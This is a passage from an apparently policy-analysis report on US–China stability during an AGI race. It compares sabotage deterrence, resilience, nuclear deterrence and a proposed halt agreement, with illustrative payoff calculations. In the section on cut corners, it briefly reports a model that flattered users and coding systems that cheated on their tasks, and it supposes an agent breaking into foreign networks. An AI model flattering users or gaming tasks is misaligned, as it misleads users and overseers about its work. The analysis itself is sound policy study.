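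Hendrycks and Khoja expect that norm to change once security officials understand what superintelligence could do. They see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They may be right that attitudes will change, but a victim of sabotage that did not share the new attitudes would not feel bound by them when choosing how to retaliate.

### The reward for haste

A threat to stop anyone who gets close to superintelligence gives a government a reason to get there before the threat can take effect. Mazarr argues that a state which got there first could then prevent its rival from attacking, which would remove the threat. Rehman and his two colleagues make a related point, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting a programme is essentially as bad for a state as having a rival wreck it, since the state loses the programme either way. If that is true, a state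 threatened with sabotage may as well keep trying to build superintelligence.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the point. Let p be the chance of reaching superintelligence before the sabotage works and V the gain from getting there. Let X be the extra loss from being sabotaged, compared with stopping voluntarily. The state gains by racing if

**p × V > (1 − p) × X**

If X is zero, as the RAND objection implies, the state races given any chance of success. For illustration, if V is 100, the state races when p is above about 17 per cent if X is 20, but only when p is above 50 per cent if X is 100.

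X is probably well above zero, because MAIM does not require a state to give up all AI. A country that avoids an intelligence recursion could keep its data centres and continue selling AI services, whereas a country that tried one might lose both. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise tying the threats to especially risky methods, so that even a determined rival has a reason to choose safer ones. They add that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down. Refusing all talks and fortifying its project would also reveal its intentions and give others grounds for what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". They do not believe a state that expected this response would race at all costs.

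Their reply is reasonable while p is low. But near the end of the race, a government may think it needs only a few more weeks. As MIRI points out, sabotage that only delays the project will not then outweigh a prize as large as lasting dominance. The threat therefore has to include punishment beyond the AI project, which raises X by making a general war more likely. However, MIRI allows that cautious leaders might still hold back if they thought sabotage would very probably succeed.

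### How far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of it. In his account the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could disarm the other, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM relies on both sides' readiness to strike early. (He concedes that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons, and would himself rely on pledges and resilience instead.)

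*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear logic as a formula. A first strike becomes worthwhile only when the prize is larger than

**V\* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π**

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can fire, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. Take D as 100 and I as 10. If π is 50 per cent, the prize must exceed 120. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to bring π down to 5 per cent, the prize must exceed 2,100. Secure retaliatory forces therefore make it safe to wait.

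In the AI race that the paper models, waiting is dangerous because a country that builds AGI and keeps control of it dominates every field, leaving the country in second place unable to retaliate. MAIM's early timing follows from the same premise, since a threat that would be useless after superintelligence arrives has to take effect beforehand. If the premise is false, there is much less need to strike early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a decisive advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require meeting demanding technical conditions.

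Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of Mazarr's description. They call MAIM "preemption" rather than retaliation, though "prevention" would be the usual word, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They use MAD mainly as a teaching aid and think it unfair to judge MAIM by MAD's standards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a proposal closer to MAD, a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that states threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure. That threat would protect data centres, while MAIM depends on keeping them exposed to attack.

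Mazarr's contrast is correct about the AI projects, but MAIM would not disarm the countries that own them. The United States or China would still have its nuclear weapons after losing a data centre, so it would not have to fire them early for fear of losing them, as a country facing a disarming strike might. Covert sabotage further reduces the pressure to escalate, because an attacker whose attempt fails has time to try again or negotiate, and the victim can respond quietly without having to satisfy an angry public.

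This only helps while covert sabotage works. *Against racing to AGI* warns that large projects may become very resistant to it, as governments protect them and AI systems find and fix their software flaws. Deterrence would then rest only on the threat of missile attack, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A government might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a breakthrough model there. The request not to fortify is meant to prevent this, but it conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy*'s aim of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, because security that stops thieves would also stop foreign saboteurs. Security is also likely to be tightest when the race is closest, so Mazarr's criticism would become more accurate as the danger grew.

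Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can tell who is responsible. But they also want early sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line, and a victim who mistakes the sabotage for a software fault will miss the warning. If the victim suspects sabotage but blames the wrong country, escalation leads to a conflict with a state that did nothing.

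Covert sabotage would also damage the AI incident channel. A Chinese official who knew that American agencies were practising sabotage would have good reason to suspect that an alert about a runaway agent was a cover story. True alerts would then reassure Beijing less, and its officials would probably be more suspicious even before any alert. Washington could promise never to use the channel as cover for sabotage, but Beijing would have no way to verify that promise.

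## The case for promising not to attack and surviving attacks

Some of the RAND analysts who reject threats of sabotage have proposed alternatives. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make AI infrastructure tough enough to survive an attack if one of them breaks the promise. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium. Karl Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger propose a related strategy, AGI Rideout, which combines resilience with new defences against AI-enabled weapons.

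### What Resilient Equilibrium involves

Under Mazarr's plan, each country would formally commit not to launch a preventive attack to stop the other's AI progress. The United States could write this commitment into its official doctrine. Mazarr doubts that the two governments trust each other enough for promises alone to work, so he treats the pledges as a base for further confidence-building measures, such as joint work against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use its new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries did not conclude that it meant to subjugate them.

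Better intelligence would accompany the promises. American agencies would learn as much as they could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse and loss of control, and trace attacks to whoever launched them. Mazarr expects this work to become more important than reporting on rival armed forces.

He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind, since a country that is nearly level has less reason to do something desperate. The same reasoning applies to China. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there, but a lead large enough to make them feel safe could frighten Beijing.

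The main part of the plan is resilience. The United States would disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, harden the rest, defend it against missiles and hackers, and keep spare capacity. Power companies, hospitals and other essential services would also prepare to keep working with damaged systems. They are far from ready. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect that infrastructure against the risks.

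Mazarr compares resilience to the secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani describes in an interview with 80,000 Hours as a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre that survives an attack can keep working but cannot hit back as a surviving missile can. Resilience lowers s, the attack's chance of success, in the inequality s × q × L > C, but it does not provide the retaliation that raises C, the attacker's cost. Mazarr therefore wants the United States to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate.

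### The bet on gradual progress

The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. Mazarr gives several reasons to expect this. In areas such as biology and strategic decision-making, so many causes interact, and chance matters so much, that greater intelligence may not bring proportionate results. Where AI does help, testing its discoveries and manufacturing the products can still take years. He also expects developers to need methods beyond those behind today's language models, and more varied computing systems, so different capabilities should arrive at different times. The Cipher Brief similarly describes AI as a continuous technology with no single threshold that gives anyone a decisive advantage.

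These are forecasts, and the one about new methods could support the opposite conclusion, since a new method might be how one laboratory suddenly jumps ahead. Gradual progress can also add up to a large advantage. If one country's capabilities grew 10 per cent a month relative to its rival's, they would be nearly ten times as great after two years. But the rival would have those two years to copy, invest or bargain, and would never have to choose between attacking immediately and losing permanently.

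If Mazarr is right, the most pressing dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist making a pathogen, a cyberattack on a power grid or an AI system causing harm on its own. Bombing a rival's data centres would prevent few of these, but better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would help with many. Spending on resilience would therefore be useful even if neither country ever planned an attack.

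### Riding out the arrival of AGI

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race is dangerous largely because governments expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes, and keep its long-term options open. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities as they appear. Countermeasures matter because a government might be tempted to use a weapon that nobody could counter.

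An anonymous blogger's critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the strategy's main protections as hardened infrastructure, duplicate capacity, dispersed sites, AI-enabled defences and protection for personnel. The strategy would also create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI to speed up the American response to new threats.

Rideout is a plan neither to win the race nor to slow it. According to the same critique, a sprint to AGI is a good strategy only if the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, the advantage lasts, rivals do not attack along the way, and society copes with the disruption. If each of these assumptions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. A slowdown could disrupt American technological progress, which Frelinger and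 Mueller want to avoid. A mutual slowdown would also need an agreement, whereas a country can build spare sites without its rival's consent.

According to the critique, the plan for a new intelligence centre is contradictory. RAND faults MAIM for assuming that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet Rideout relies on spies to notice dangerous new uses of AI in time. But the two tasks differ, because a new weapon usually needs building and testing, which leaves more traces than a better algorithm does. Mistakes would also do less harm under Rideout. After a false alarm, the United States might waste money on an unnecessary countermeasure, whereas under MAIM it might attack a harmless data centre.

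### Three ways to avert a preventive attack

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three kinds, which have different weaknesses: protecting the targets, threatening the potential attacker and reassuring it.

The right protection depends on the target. A concrete wall may help a data centre survive a missile, but it won't stop a foreign agent from bribing a researcher. Most of the burden comes before any attack, because the country has to spend money, duplicate investments and work more slowly. The more it expects to gain from reaching AGI first, the more it will resent the delay. An attacker can still look for whatever remains unprotected. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of an adversary stirring up local resentment against data centres and the power and water projects that serve them, which air defences could not stop.

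**Threats.** The United States already pays for armed forces designed to deter China, so threatening to retaliate may cost it less than protecting every target. But Mueller doubts that damaging the attacker's own AI sector would be punishment enough, since a country that was losing the race might happily accept damage to both sides. A government could make harsher retaliation more believable by placing data centres near cities, which is the opposite of what MAIM's supporters recommend. No threat works well if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. (Attacks that are small enough to hide may also do less damage, which limits their appeal.)

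To reassure each other, American and Chinese companies could exchange technology, or the United States could develop AI with allies that might restrain it. Such measures work only if the rival believes them. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, especially actions that contradict a government's words. Chinese officials could easily find support for such suspicions. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a call for the United States to consider attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. A former official does not set American policy, but the report could make it harder for a president to convince Beijing that the United States would never consider such an attack.

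Governments can combine these approaches, though some conflict with each other. A country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology with the rival could also help it mount an attack.

Mueller sees no such conflict in getting better at tracing cyberattacks. In the earlier example of quiet sabotage, an intrusion cost the attacker 1 and had an expected value of 1.8. If the victim could trace one intrusion in ten and respond with a penalty of 20, the attacker's expected cost would rise to 3, making the intrusion no longer worthwhile.

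### What resilience does to the decision to attack

In the earlier example of a deliberate attack, with q at 0.9, lowering s from 0.3 to 0.2 cut the expected gain from 27 to 18, below the cost of 20, so the state held back. It would hold back even if it were certain of losing, because with q at 1 and L at 100 the expected gain would only equal the cost. The strongest argument for resilience is that an attack likely to fail remains unattractive however strong the racing pressure becomes, whereas transparency stops working if it reveals that the rival is about to win.

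Duplicate sites can lower s considerably, as long as they do not share a weakness. Suppose either of two sites could finish a project alone, and an attack has an independent 30 per cent chance of disabling each. The table also includes a case where both sites share a weakness, such as the same flawed software, that might let an attacker disable them together.

| Arrangement | Chance of stopping the project (s) | Expected gain at q = 0.9 | Result if C = 20 |
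|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 30% | 27 | Attacks |
| Two sites with no shared weakness | 9% | 8.1 | Holds back |
| Two sites, with a 10% chance of disabling both through a shared weakness | 18% | 16.3 | Holds back |
| Two sites, with a 15% chance of disabling both through a shared weakness | 23% | 20.4 | Attacks |

The last row shows how a second site could cost billions of dollars and still fail to deter an attack. Shared weaknesses are likely in this industry. The advocacy group ARI (2026) notes that only a handful of companies build the models that other sectors depend on, so a vulnerability in one model can spread to the software built on it. ARI wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector.

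Mueller recommends having experts play the attacker, because the most serious vulnerabilities might not be obvious. He also counts spare capacity in allied countries as a form of resilience. Hosting it could put those allies at risk, though. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may become more attractive targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

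In practice, s is the attacker's estimate, so a spare site deters only attackers who know about it. A government would have to reveal that it had enough spare capacity to survive an attack while keeping the location of that capacity secret. The attacker could also misjudge the evidence. Rendall and colleagues think the danger of miscalculation could be especially great in a crisis, when leaders have to deal with a flood of AI-generated data and decide quickly.

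Private companies own most of the American targets and may not want to pay to protect them against an attack they do not expect. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* questions RAND's description of Rideout as relatively low-cost and warns that it could amount to a tax on innovation. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, sees less of a conflict and argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive AI strategy. Even so, a company a few months ahead of its competitors has an obvious reason to delay building a spare site.

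### If progress is sudden

Mazarr concedes that his conclusions could change if there is a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence. The intelligence recursion that MAIM's supporters fear, in which AI development proceeds without humans, could be such a threshold, though Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls removing humans entirely "a big if".

In a recursion, the defender would have to be much more resilient. If the loss from coming second doubled from 100 to 200, an attack with a 20 per cent chance of success would have an expected gain of 36 at q = 0.9. To keep the gain below 20, the defender would have to reduce that chance to about 11 per cent. If the loss doubled again, the limit would be under 6 per cent.

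Keeping up with rivals would also become much harder, and the *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that surviving the transition might then only delay a country's irrelevance. The country's data centres could survive every attack but still be running obsolete models.

Countermeasures might not arrive in time either. In a thought experiment from an OpenAI paper, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would already be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service. The scenario shows how Rideout could fail even if American officials recognised the threat, because their planning and purchasing might be too slow.

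Mazarr says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for moments when events move faster than he expects. Some would hold up better than others. A pledge not to attack would be under the greatest strain when a government thought that keeping it meant permanent defeat. Hardened buildings and spare sites would remain, and a short race could make them more useful. A rival that expected to lose within six weeks but needed three months to find and disable every spare site would gain little by attacking. However, a government that foresaw this problem might attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

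Even if progress is gradual, leaders may not see it that way. Mazarr expects the uneven progress of AI to be obvious enough to calm them. Mueller is less confident, and advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. But he points out that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate, because dramatic predictions attract investment, and that the American government has a small voice by comparison.

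### If hardening looks like preparation for a breakaway

Chinese leaders might see stronger American data centres as preparation for a breakaway. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that RAND assumes Beijing thinks about stability as American analysts do, but the report gives no evidence of how Chinese officials would react. Arms races raise the same general problem. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explains that steps a country takes for its own security can threaten others, especially when defensive and offensive capabilities look alike.

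Mueller replies that most measures to protect AI infrastructure give a country little power to attack anyone. This is true of thicker walls and backup generators. Unlike missile defence, hardening American data centres would also leave China able to retaliate, because it would not stop Chinese missiles from reaching American cities. In the Cold War, missiles in hardened silos were similarly less alarming than missile defences.

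But unlike a missile in its silo, the models in a protected data centre might become more powerful. Protection can also make a breakaway more attractive. In one of the earlier examples, a state needed a chance of success above 50 per cent to make racing worthwhile despite the threat of sabotage. If hardening its data centres raised that chance from 40 to 60 per cent, the state would have reason to race, even if it had hardened them purely out of fear. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable.

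The United States and China would be wise to harden their data centres well before either thinks that the race is nearly over, because hardening them later could prompt an attack. Suppose that preventing a US win is worth 100 to Beijing, that an attack has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, and that the harm to Beijing from attacking is 20. If Beijing gives the United States a 70 per cent chance of winning, the expected gain from attacking is 21. That is only just more than the harm, so a cautious government might wait a year for better information. If it knew that hardening would lower the attack's chance of success to 20 per cent by then, it would have to attack now or give up the option. If Beijing gave the United States only a 50 per cent chance of winning, the expected gain from attacking immediately would be 15, so the same hardening would not prompt an attack.

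Governments could also make fortification look less threatening by announcing the programme years in advance and protecting ordinary commercial data centres as well as the most advanced projects. A sudden effort to fortify one secret laboratory would look much more threatening, probably with good reason.

Washington would have to describe its aims carefully. Frelinger and Mueller state that Rideout is not meant to win the race, but RAND later published a broader strategy called "Freedom of Action". According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, that strategy, like Rideout, involves spending money now to keep American options open, but its stated aim is to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage". A Chinese analyst who read both documents could reasonably wonder which strategy any new fortifications were meant to serve.

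Promises not to attack would be easier to believe if both sides could survive an attack. If Chinese data centres were hard to destroy, an American pledge not to attack them would only rule out something that was unlikely to work anyway, and Beijing would need to rely less on American goodwill. Washington therefore has some reason to welcome Chinese hardening. However, its chip controls make hardening more difficult by limiting how much spare computing capacity China can keep.

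## The case for relying on nuclear deterrence, and the case for limiting the race

Pledges and spare data centres matter most when a government is so afraid of losing the race that it might attack. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a government with nuclear weapons has less to fear than most writers on AGI assume, because AGI would leave nuclear deterrence in place and the loser of the race would still be safe from conquest. People who want to limit the race, however, think the fear is reasonable and that hotlines and pledges can do little about it while the race goes on.

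### Why a nuclear power might survive coming second

Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A small country can therefore protect itself from a much larger one. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet it can deter an American invasion without a great-power ally. Likewise, a country that used AGI to multiply its output and build swarms of drones would still find it very dangerous to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

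AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence only if it allowed a strike that completely disarmed the rival or a defence that stopped nearly every warhead. Fearon considers both unlikely, even with AI far more capable than humans.

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan under real conditions. Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea. If the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of sinking each one, it has a 90 per cent chance of sinking them all. If its chance against each is 90 per cent, its chance of sinking them all falls to 35 per cent. AGI might produce better simulations, but without a real test the attacker could not be sure which figure was right, and one surviving submarine could destroy several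 cities.

The defender could also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that decoys and other deceptions can complicate it almost without limit. If AI made submarines easy to detect at sea, those carrying missiles could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. A cyberattack would probably disable the command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. Fearon expects governments to guard against such attacks by isolating command systems more strictly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

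A perfect defence would face similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can multiply the number of objects to track. A state that lost faith in its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or release undersea drones near its rival's ports. Smugglers move huge quantities of drugs past governments determined to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.

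These remedies might preserve deterrence, but they are also alarming. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could fall into the wrong hands, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers.

He also doubts that AGI would let its owner dictate terms without invading. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the weaker side can keep raising the risk of nuclear war. The result therefore depends on how much each side cares as well as how strong it is. The United States has far more nuclear weapons than North Korea but has not been able to make it stop developing them.

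Nuclear deterrence protects only vital interests. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon also makes an exception for AI that could control minds, though he thinks this fanciful. He adds that if AGI is assumed to have any power that physics permits, racing makes little sense anyway, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

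In the inequality s × q × L > C, Fearon's argument implies a smaller L, the loss from a rival's victory. With s at 0.3 and C at 20, a state certain of losing the race (q = 1) would attack only if L were above about 67. If its leaders put the loss at 50, they would hold back even in the final week of the race. This is an advantage over measures that work only while the race still looks open.

Nuclear weapons also raise C, the cost of attacking. Mueller thinks crippling America's large AI industry would take more than a few small strikes, so the attacker would have to worry about a nuclear response. But he is sure that some sabotage would be too limited or ambiguous to carry much of that risk, and neither side knows exactly where that threshold is.

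Confidence in the arsenal may also reduce the danger of a flash war. Horowitz (2026) argues that states more confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed.

### Whether leaders would believe it

In July 2025 Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND's summary lists the six: preventive attack, accidents, new opportunities for aggression, cheaper wars, leaders seeking a foreign distraction from upheaval at home, and bad advice from AI. They think none of these is likely to lead directly to a major war, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. They say institutions, human oversight and crisis management reduce the risk further.

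Their optimism therefore depends partly on the sort of measures that Washington and Beijing are still setting up. Leaders' record of managing crises also comes from times when they had at least hours to think.

Mueller helped to write that article, but he qualifies it in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how soon it arrives or what it can do. The volume's editors apply this to Fearon's case: even if a disarming strike is a fantasy, a government that thinks its rival will soon be able to carry one out might attack to prevent it.

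Leaders have plenty of reasons to believe such things. Mueller lists four powers that AGI's advocates have said it could provide: irresistible military and cyber offence, protection against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. Fearon answers the first two in detail, at least as they bear on conquest, and argues that growth would not lead to conquest either. His answer to the fourth is mainly his judgement that it is far-fetched. A nuclear-armed submarine in Lake Qinghai would do little to reassure a leader who feared losing control of public opinion.

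One of Fearon's own examples supports both sides of the disagreement. Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The United States could not have stopped a full Russian missile attack, so Russia was responding to a defence that did not yet exist, which supports Mueller. But Russia responded by building a weapon rather than attacking, as Fearon would expect.

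Much depends on whether a frightened government has time for the calmer response. Brundage points out that Cold War deterrence became somewhat stable only after long work on strategy, diplomacy and confidence-building, while AI could transform the situation in weeks or months. Fearon would reply that the leader in the race needs time too, because an AI's design for a new weapon is useless until factories have made the weapon and soldiers have learned to use it. This argument is convincing for submarine sensors and missile defences, but less so for cyberattacks, which need little manufacturing. A government that expected a cyberattack might not wait to find out whether its printed codes were good enough.

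### How racing could provoke an attack

Those who want to limit the race doubt that reassurance about nuclear weapons will be enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. One is that the first country to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which would require overcoming nuclear deterrence. Another is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to their existence, and might risk war to stop it.

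Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival could hope to keep a limited cyber or conventional attack from escalating to nuclear war, because Washington would also want to avoid one. The rival could then prefer a small chance of nuclear retaliation to permanent subjection. Statements by supporters of racing add to the fear of subjection. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

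Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they reject all of them:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might keep its progress secret. But rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
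- Its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning themselves. But then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety, though supporters of racing often say that a lead would provide that time.

The United States gains little by racing if rivals can steal American models. Security good enough to prevent theft would give those rivals more reason to attack.

The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it does not prove them. Fearon rejects the first. If he is right, there is little military reason to race, and if he is wrong, racing is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman say. Either way, a race for military dominance looks like a mistake. This conclusion does not extend to ordinary competition for better products and faster growth, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to the United States seeking a general lead in technology.

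The third condition resembles the narrow and disputed American lead of late 2026. A closer race may be less likely to provoke a deliberate attack, but it gives developers more reason to hurry.

### Cut corners

Brundage worries most about this hurry. In 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

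He concedes that some of the speed came from better testing. But he argues that if better testing were the whole explanation, companies would have fixed more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely used coding systems cheated on their tasks. These examples come from commercial products, but he expects the same habits to do more harm as armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt the technology.

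The main concern is that an accident could lead to war. A laboratory that shortens its tests is more likely to release an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, and a hotline only helps officials explain the intrusion afterwards. Brundage wants governments to agree on minimum standards for safety and security, check that others follow them, and reward those that do. Violators could lose access to advanced chips, face tariffs or, in extreme cases, face a credible threat of force.

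### When a state would hold back

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too. The table shows one state's payoffs in their illustration.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
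| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. The state's average payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races, so it should hold back whenever p is above one in nine. With these payoffs, even a rather suspicious government would show restraint.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 for winning alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy. If winning alone were worth 9, the state would hold back only if p were above 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and the state would race however much it trusted its rival. A government that is close to winning, and sure it can control its AI, may well value winning that highly.

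Another of their examples shows how much reassurance a government might need. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if the US builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence despite the danger to everyone. An agreement would change its mind only by bringing the chance of Chinese cheating below 10 per cent. If American officials became more confident in their safety methods and put the chance of losing control at 2 per cent, the chance of cheating would have to fall below 2 per cent. Progress in safety could therefore make restraint harder to negotiate.

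### An agreement to stop

The most detailed proposal for such restraint is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent human extinction, but they think a halt would also reduce the risk of war.

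The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. It would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with its approval and monitoring, and would not restrict smaller ones. The ban is strict enough to cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Existing models could stay in use, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

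The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would otherwise make its limits on computing ineffective. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, so its developers could train it without approval.

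Proponents of an agreement to limit the race acknowledge its costs. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers. New methods that needed less computing could undermine the limits. Because the chips would still exist, a country that left the agreement might get close to superintelligence before others could stop it. This last weakness may add the most to the risk of war, since one suspicious move could quickly renew the pressure to race.

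Another objection to a long halt is that it would extend the uncertain years before AGI, which Sarah Kreps considers the dangerous ones. She would rather move through them quickly and openly. The better the inspections, the weaker this objection would be.

The agreement also lacks political support. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept it, and Trump has since rejected global AI regulation. A halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

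### The problem of trust

Racing makes governments suspicious, so they may be least able to agree on limits when they most need them. Scher and colleagues answer that the agreement they propose does not require trust. They assume each side will suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject a system of voluntary declarations and give special weight to what American and Chinese agencies can check for themselves. The two governments could begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add stricter limits as political support grew.

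Katzke and Futerman also rely on verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and inspections have worked under those conditions before. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Both views could be right, since one vast training project may be easier to recognise than the many military uses of an ordinary model.

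Inspections can replace trust in a rival's word, but each government must still be willing to let the inspectors in. Starting gradually could help governments become willing, if there is enough time.

### What each view implies for the other measures

If Fearon is right, hotlines are most useful between the people who control nuclear weapons. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. An AI incident channel would help in such a crisis if an AI agent got into a nuclear command system. Openness about AI projects would matter less, because Beijing could strengthen its own missile force without knowing what an American laboratory was doing, though it would have to believe that the force could survive whatever the laboratory produced.

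Pledges not to attack data centres would add little protection against a large strike, because nuclear weapons already deter one. They could help more against small acts of sabotage, but those are the easiest attacks to deny. A promise to keep AI agents out of nuclear command systems would address Fearon's remaining worry more directly.

If the race itself is the problem, a hotline may still be a useful first step because it can limit the damage from accidents, but it does not reduce the haste that makes them more likely. Brundage also suggests joint safety research, visits to laboratories and advance notice of major new models. Transparency would eventually have to become mandatory, because no government would stop racing while it suspected that its rival was still racing.

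Pledges not to attack are harder to reconcile with this view. Scher and colleagues would let members go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project that threatened to produce superintelligence, and Brundage would keep the option of threatening force. A promise never to attack AI infrastructure would therefore need an exception for enforcing the limits. Brundage argues that enforcement differs from a pre-emptive strike because it responds to the violation of a clear standard, but a government losing the race would have a strong incentive to find a violation.

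## Have hotlines worked in past crises?

Almost every view of how to keep the peace includes a hotline, even if only as a first step. Moscow and Washington have had one since 1963 and have used it at several dangerous moments. Washington and Beijing have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. But Chinese officials have often been unwilling to answer American calls in a crisis, for reasons that have little to do with equipment.

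### From Cuba to the hotline

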